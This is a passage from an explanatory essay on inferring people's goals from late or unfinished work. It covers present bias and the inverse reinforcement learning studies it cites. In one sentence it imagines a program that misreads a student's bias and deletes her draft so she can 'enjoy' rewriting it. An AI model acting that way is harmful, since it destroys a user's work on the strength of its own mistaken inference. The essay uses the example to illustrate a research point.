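A naive procrastinator may not respond to higher stakes until they pass a threshold. The consultant puts off her checking when each day's delay loses her 2 units. She still puts it off when the loss doubles to 4, because waiting feels like losing 0.7 × (10 + 4) = 9.8 units, compared with 10 for doing the work at once. At 4.3 units she does it immediately. In all three cases she predicts that she will do the checking on day 19. If a moderate penalty has no effect on a delay but a slightly larger one eliminates it, and the forecast stays the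 same, that is a sign of present bias. It isn't proof, because someone with a single competing job to finish might also switch all at once when the penalty outweighs that job.

Wishful thinking has the reverse effect, changing people's forecasts but barely changing their behaviour, as with the taxpayers who expected refunds. But those taxpayers were not part of a randomized experiment, and people who are owed a refund may differ from others in many ways.

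Augenblick and Rabin's transcription experiment came closer to a controlled test, because it varied the wage and recorded both predictions and choices. According to Bisin and Hyndman, participants foresaw only 10 to 24 percent of their own present bias. The larger study that Breig and colleagues planned would also record plans and later choices, at pay of 6, 12 and 18 cents per set of sliders. In both designs, pay depends on how much people do, not on whether they finish by a certain date. To test planned lateness, experimenters would have to randomly assign different penalties for lateness, ask each person for a forecast once she knows her penalty, and record when she starts and finishes.

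The responses below are those to expect when each explanation is the only one at work.

| Lever | Mistaken estimate | Low priority | Naive present bias | Forgetting | Confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about how long such work takes | Longer estimate and earlier start | No change | No change | No change | The facts may also remind or embarrass her |
| Record of her own past delays | Later forecast or less delay | No change | More commitment demand; work changes only if she could delay repeatedly | She may set an alarm | Wish to please or look consistent; she may blame the wrong cause |
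| Offer of a binding earlier deadline | Little interest, unless it seems free | Refusal | Refusal, unless she partly foresees her bias | She may accept it as a reminder | Full calendar; overconfidence; hope of an easier day |
| Unexpected reminder | Little change | No change | She puts the work off again | Prompt finish | It may signal impatience; she may not read it |
| Larger penalty, announced before the start | Small change in forecast and start; she may rush later | Forecast, start and delivery all move earlier | Forecast stays; delay persists, then ends abruptly above some level | Little change, unless she sets an alarm | Wishful forecasts; lack of money or time |

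## How can a program infer goals from late or unfinished work?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards, which are numbers for how good each outcome is, and the program works out how to act to collect as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes what someone does and looks for the rewards that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions, and with late work the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

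### Treating every error as noise

The usual assumption is that people mostly choose what is best for them but sometimes slip at random. The chance that a person takes action a is then proportional to

exp(α × EU(a))

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, and α measures how reliably she chooses well. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she always takes the best action.

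Suppose a program of this kind has Marta's twelve late reports as data and treats each as a choice between being on time and being late. With α set to 1, it compares two hypotheses, that she values being on time 1 unit more than being late, or 1 unit less. She would be late 27 percent of the time under the first and 73 percent under the second, so each late report multiplies the odds in favor of the second by about 2.7. After twelve reports, the odds that she prefers being late are about 163,000 to 1.

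Marta is always late because she expects six days of work every time, whereas random errors would sometimes have made her early. The program has no term for a mistaken belief, so it can explain this pattern only as a preference.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If all errors are random, a program can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as harmful. A program that blamed steep discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

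### Inferring beliefs and biases along with goals

Other researchers had already inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) added inconsistency over time, which gave the program more possible explanations for people's behavior.

Their simulated person multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), the same kind of formula that Gabaix and Laibson derived from poor foresight. She judges an action by

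EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + average EU(next action, d + 1)

The delay d is 0 when a person acts. A naive person predicts her next action as if d were still counted from today, whereas a sophisticated person knows that d will be 0 again when she takes that action.

She may also be wrong about the world. She starts with a probability for each state it might be in and updates these by Bayes' rule as she observes more. The program therefore has five things to infer: her initial beliefs, her utilities, her discount rate k, her reliability α, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. It tries many combinations and calculates

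P(combination | actions) ∝ P(actions | combination) × P(combination)

The first factor on the right is the chance that such a person would have done what the program observed, and the second is how plausible the combination was beforehand.

The test setting was a small map on which a person walks to lunch, with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. In one episode she takes a long way round to the café. She might be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route because she knows it would tempt her. But if the noodle shop, which is on the longer route, is closed, she may have gone there for noodles without knowing that, then settled for the café. The program's conclusion about noodles depends on what she believed. If she was fairly sure the shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of how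 much she likes them.

If Ana believed the report would take six days, starting on day 15 was a sensible way to deliver it at about the right time, just as the long route is a sensible way to get noodles for someone who believes the shop is open. A program that allows for Ana's belief can infer from her start date that she may have wanted to be nearly on time.

Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the long route and 31 to explain an episode in which the walker heads for the café and ends up in a doughnut shop. In both cases, the three most common explanations were also the three that the program scored highest. False beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. The program scored temptation lower because it explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. The café has to be attractive enough for her to set out, but not so attractive that she can walk past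 the doughnuts. Present bias needs a similar balance to explain a report that someone starts and keeps putting off, so a program should score it lower than an explanation that works for a wide range of preferences.

In a last test, the walker chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. It treated her detour to the café as an attempt to avoid temptation, and so as evidence of what she wanted when the doughnuts were not close by. A program that did not account for inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

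Of 50 human judges, 54 percent also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly split. Agreement with human judges is also a weak standard, since people may misread one another's lateness in the same way. The test does show that a program can reasonably infer a preference for the option someone chose less often.

### Waiting until the last day

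*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, applies the same approach to procrastination. In its example, a person has about ten days to do a job that takes 1 unit of effort, and each day she waits reduces the eventual reward by 0.1 units. She does the job on the last possible day. One program assumes that she doesn't discount the future and makes random errors. Another also allows for the possibility that she is naive and discounts by the formula above.

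With two days left, the first program infers with near certainty that the reward is worth less to her than the effort. It estimates a 0.5 percent chance that she will do the job at the last minute, while the second program estimates about 20 percent. The second estimate is only 20 percent because she may really not care, or may discount so steeply that she won't work even on the last day.

A reward of 4 units and a k of 2 would produce this behaviour. On the first day, working at once seems worth 4/3 − 1, or about 0.33 units, because the reward comes a step later. Working the next day seems worth 3.9/5 − 1/3, or about 0.45, so she waits, and she keeps waiting each day for the same reason. After eight days the reward has fallen to 3.2 units and she can't wait any longer. Working now seems worth 3.2/3 − 1, or about 0.07, which is slightly better than not working at all. The job was worth four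 times the effort to her from the start, but for eight days she acted as if she didn't want to do it.

When she finally does the job, the first program has to revise its estimates completely. It now infers that the reward is large and that she chooses almost at random, since she passed up a good option day after day. The second program raises its estimate of the reward and hardly changes its estimate of how reliably she chooses.

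Neither program in the textbook's example allows for a mistaken estimate of the work. Someone who waited because she thought the job would take an hour, and then found it took all day, would leave the same record, and the second program would classify her as a procrastinator.

### Inferring what someone has forgotten

Later programs replace random noise with other specific limits. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both people's goals and how much computation those people put into planning. This approach would allow for a consultant whose report is late because she planned the first few steps of the work but didn't think as far ahead as the revisions.

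*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) starts from the idea that a person may plan perfectly well from beliefs that are wrong because she has forgotten something. While she is still acting, the program infers how forgetful she is and what she currently believes.

They tested it on a simulated maze. An object lies in a room at one end of a corridor, and the other end branches left and right. The person has to look at the object, remember it, and go to the branch that holds a matching one. At every step, each of her memories of the object has a chance θ of disappearing. If θ is 0, she looks once and goes straight to the matching branch. If it is 0.4, she stays for more looks. This makes sense because a single memory has only about a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of four lasts that long is about 62 percent. At 0.7, she sets off, forgets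 and goes back to check. At 1, she takes a random branch without looking.

These people all want the same thing, but an observer who didn't know about their memories might think the one who keeps going back is in no hurry and the one who never looks doesn't care which branch she takes.

The program starts with many guesses about θ. For each guess, it simulates different memories that a person with that θ might have at the moment, works out what she would believe and do with each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predicted her actual move. In an example where θ was 0.4, the program at first couldn't distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both lead to similar moves. Averaged over all the values Zhu and colleagues tried, the error had fallen by 90 percent after 45 steps, and the estimate was within 0.01 of the true value after 100.

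They also trained an assistant that could remind the person of what she had seen, for a small penalty, or tell her where to go, for a larger one. It mostly left people alone if θ was 0.3 or less, gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful people, and relied on directions when θ was 0.9 or more, since those people would forget a reminder at once.

These results come from simulated people who forget in exactly the way the program assumes. More importantly for late work, the program is given the person's goal from the start. If a client was sure that the consultant wanted to deliver on time, a similar program might infer that she had forgotten her draft on day 18. But he couldn't use it to find out whether she wanted to deliver on time, because he would have supplied that as an assumption.

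### Combining a forecast, feedback and regret

A program can avoid that assumption by treating what she wants as one of the unknowns and using evidence other than her dates. In the following example, all the probabilities are invented. A consultant delivered a report late, and her client thinks it equally likely that she misjudged how long it would take or gave the deadline a low priority. He also knows that she had forecast she would be on time, that she revised her plan for the next report after he showed her how long the last one took, and that she says she regrets the delay.

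| Evidence | Chance if she made a mistaken estimate | Chance if the deadline was a low priority | Odds of a mistaken estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late report only | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Forecast of on-time delivery | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Plan revised after feedback | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16 to 1 |
| Regret | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.4 to 1 |

Each row multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities. The forecast and the revised plan together raise the probability of a mistaken estimate from 50 to 94 percent. Adding an expression of regret raises it only to 96 percent, because people who planned to be late often say they are sorry too.

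The result is sensitive to the inputs. If people who don't care about a deadline revised their plans 30 percent of the time instead of 10, perhaps to look cooperative, the first two pieces of evidence would give odds of 5.3 to 1 in favor of a mistake, instead of 16 to 1. If the client had instead started out thinking low priority was four times as likely as a mistake, the odds would fall from 16 to 1 to 4 to 1.

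Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know why she was late. A forecast and an expression of regret may not be, because a wish to please the client can produce both. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 consultants, whatever the reason for their lateness, are so eager to please that they always promise to be on time and apologize afterwards. The figures below leave the overall chances of a forecast and of regret unchanged.

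| Out of 100 late consultants | Mistaken estimate | Low priority |
|---|---|---|
| Eager to please: forecast on-time delivery and express regret | 30 | 30 |
| Others who forecast on-time delivery | 50 | 0 |
| Those among the others who also express regret | about 29 | 0 |
| Total with both forecast and regret | about 59 | 30 |

The forecast and the regret together now favour a mistaken estimate by only about 2 to 1, not the 3.7 to 1 that comes from multiplying their separate odds. Adding the revised plan brings the odds to 11.7 to 1. Without the regret they would be 16 to 1. The regret lowers them because everyone in the low-priority group who promised to be on time also apologizes, while some of the people who made an honest mistake do not. Treating the forecast and the regret as independent would give 22.4 to 1, nearly twice the correct figure, and would make the regret appear to raise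 the odds.

The example also leaves out present bias. Suppose the client starts by treating all three explanations as equally likely, and that a naive procrastinator would have a 0.8 probability of forecasting on-time delivery and a 0.3 probability of revising her plan after feedback. After the client sees both, the probability of a mistaken estimate is 64 percent, present bias 32 percent and low priority 4 percent. A mistaken estimate is still 16 times as likely as low priority, but the client can no longer be nearly certain that she misjudged the work.

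### Why any goal can fit the behaviour

The client had to supply the probabilities himself, and a program can't learn them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A program has to separate what a person wants from how she turns those wants into actions. If it assumes nothing about how she does this, her behaviour is compatible with any goal.

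The proof, as Shah and colleagues explain, is simple. Any goal can be paired with a way of planning that ignores the goal and always produces the actions the program observed. The consultant might care a great deal about the deadline but plan in a way that makes her start on day 15 regardless. She might also want to be seven days late and plan perfectly, or want the exact opposite and always choose the worst way to get it. All three explanations predict her start date equally well, and would still do so after a thousand reports.

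Most people would reject the first and third accounts as absurd and look for something simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough. If a report is late, for example, "she does whatever she wants" is about as simple as an explanation can be, and it implies that she wanted to be late. An account in which she cares about the deadline but leaves mishaps out of her estimates takes longer to state, even when it is true.

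The theorem allows for every possible kind of irrationality, but a program doesn't generally do better even if it knows exactly which bias a person has, as Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In Heidhues and Strack's result on timing data, the observer didn't know how strongly a person discounted the future. Here the program knows the discounting formula exactly and has unlimited data, but it still can't recover what the person values.

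Skalse and Abate describe a woman who can buy a gym membership and then either exercise or go home. Buying is worth −1 to her, exercising is worth −16, and one step after exercising she gets a benefit worth 30. She divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At first, buying and exercising seems worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising seems worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. If she is naive, she buys the membership and then goes home.

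Suppose a second woman has the same discounting but simply enjoys buying a membership, which is worth 1 to her. Exercising is worth −1, and she gets no benefit from it. Buying at the first step and exercising at the second then have exactly the same values for her as for the first woman. Even if both women made random slips, they would make them equally often.

Without discounting, the first woman would gain 13 units from buying the membership and exercising, and would lose 1 from buying it and going home. The second would gain 1 from buying it and going home, and nothing from buying it and exercising. A program that pushed both to exercise would help the first woman do what she wants in the long run, but would only annoy the second. Similarly, a consultant who accepts a contract and never writes the report may want it finished, or may only have liked being asked.

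Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity occurs in nearly every task that ends after a limited number of steps. For any set of values, another set produces the same behaviour in the person observed but would lead a consistent person to act differently. The main exception is a consistent person who discounts the first step by exactly the same factor as the person observed. In the gym example, that person would discount it by half and would not exercise in either case.

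The theorems cover only behaviour. If the program could also ask the two women whether they expected to exercise, the first would say yes and the second no.

### Learning a person's errors on other tasks

A programmer who wants to get around these theorems has to add assumptions, and there are many to choose from. *What are biases, anyway?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers very different kinds of things, and reports that none of its toy examples seemed to work in general. When work is late, one bias may be a wrong number in a time estimate, while another may be an extra weight on today's effort.

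A program can learn what errors people make from tasks where it already knows what they want, then allow for those errors on other tasks. This assumes that people make the same errors on both. Reddy, Dragan and Levine used this approach in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) to learn people's false beliefs about what their actions would do.

In the late-report case, the client could offer a separate twelve-day job due on day 20, with a bonus so large that nobody would choose to miss the deadline. Planned lateness is then zero, so the consultant's start date shows how long she thinks the job will take. Ana starts on day 14 and so expects six days of work, while Ruth starts on day 8 and expects twelve. In the earlier model, a consultant who starts the ordinary report on day 15 plans to be late by her duration estimate minus five days. The program can therefore work out that Ana planned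 to finish that report one day late and Ruth seven days late.

This comparison works only if people make the same errors on both jobs. A large bonus might make Ana check her records for once. She would then start the bonus job on day 8 and look as though she had planned to be late with the ordinary report. A procrastinator might start the bonus job late even though she knows how long it takes, and the program would mistake her present bias for an underestimate.

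Shah and colleagues tested a more ambitious version, in which the program learns a person's whole way of planning without a list of possible biases. They simulated six kinds of people moving around a grid towards rewarding squares, including perfect planners, naive and sophisticated discounters, and overconfident planners. Each kind came in two versions, one of which also made random slips. Each program received 8,000 demonstrations. One program was given the goals in 7,000 of these and had to infer them in the rest. Another was given none of the goals but started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the goals each program inferred.

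| Program | Average of all twelve | Overconfident | Overconfident, with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assumes random slips | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Learns planning from known goals | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learns planning and goals together | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| The same, without first assuming near-perfect planning | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

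On average, a program that learned how people plan did better than one that assumed a fixed model. But knowing the goals on other tasks did not help it with overconfident people, who are the closest to the planning fallacy because they overestimate the chance of each step's most likely outcome and so give too little weight to mishaps. For these people, it did worse than a program that assumed perfect planning when there were no slips, and worse than one that assumed random slips when there were some.

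Part of the problem was the neural network that imitated people's planning. When people planned perfectly, a program with an exact model of planning scored 98.1 percent, while the one that learned from known goals scored 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, but they expected the loss to shrink as such networks improved. They tested only simulated people on simple maps.

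The last row of the table shows the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described. When the program did not assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, the goals it inferred were almost worthless, but it predicted behaviour better than the other versions. On new maps it correctly predicted 72 percent of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64 percent for the version that made the assumption. A client's program might likewise predict the exact day each report will arrive but be wrong about whether the consultant wanted it to arrive then.

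### Choosing between short stretches of work

Another approach is to ask people to compare two short sequences of events, which researchers call partial trajectories because they stop before the outcome is known. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people's answers depend on what they expect to happen next. They propose that a program should score each sequence as

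rewards during the sequence + expected value of where it ends

The second term contains the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. The program infers the two terms separately and uses only the rewards to describe what she wants.

Suppose that on day 8 the client asks Ana to choose between a week of work on the report and a free week that would leave the report unstarted on day 15. She chooses the free week. It is worth 7 units to her, and she expects to lose only half a unit by finishing one day late. A program that scored only the week itself would conclude that she prefers free time to working. A program that assumed her beliefs were correct would conclude that she minds being seven days late less than she enjoys a free week. In fact, she would lose 24.5 units by being seven days late. With Marklund and Van Roy's score, the program can attribute her choice to optimism about when she will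 finish, provided it has enough other choices to compare.

The rewards inferred this way provably match the person's real goals under two conditions. First, rewards must be able to represent her goals. Second, her choices must reflect a consistent view of what will happen after the sequence, and in that view the sequence must have no permanent effect. A report so late that it ended her career would break the second condition.

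In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. Although their choices differed, the program inferred the same goal for both people. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, far more than any client could ask for.

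Marklund and Van Roy found that the program learned faster when both sequences ended in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancel out. The client can use this by describing both schedules through to delivery. In one, the consultant starts on day 8 and delivers on day 20. In the other, she has seven free days, starts on day 15 and delivers on day 27. Given their gains and losses in the earlier model, Ana chooses the first and Ruth the second. Neither has to estimate how long the report takes, because both schedules include the start and delivery dates.

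The descriptions should continue until the client has got over any annoyance. Otherwise, Ruth's answer will partly reflect her guess about how angry he would be. She also loses nothing by misstating a hypothetical choice, so she might pick the punctual schedule to make a good impression. If the client offered both schedules for the next report, at the same fee, and held her to the one she picked, she would have to give up her free week to make that impression.
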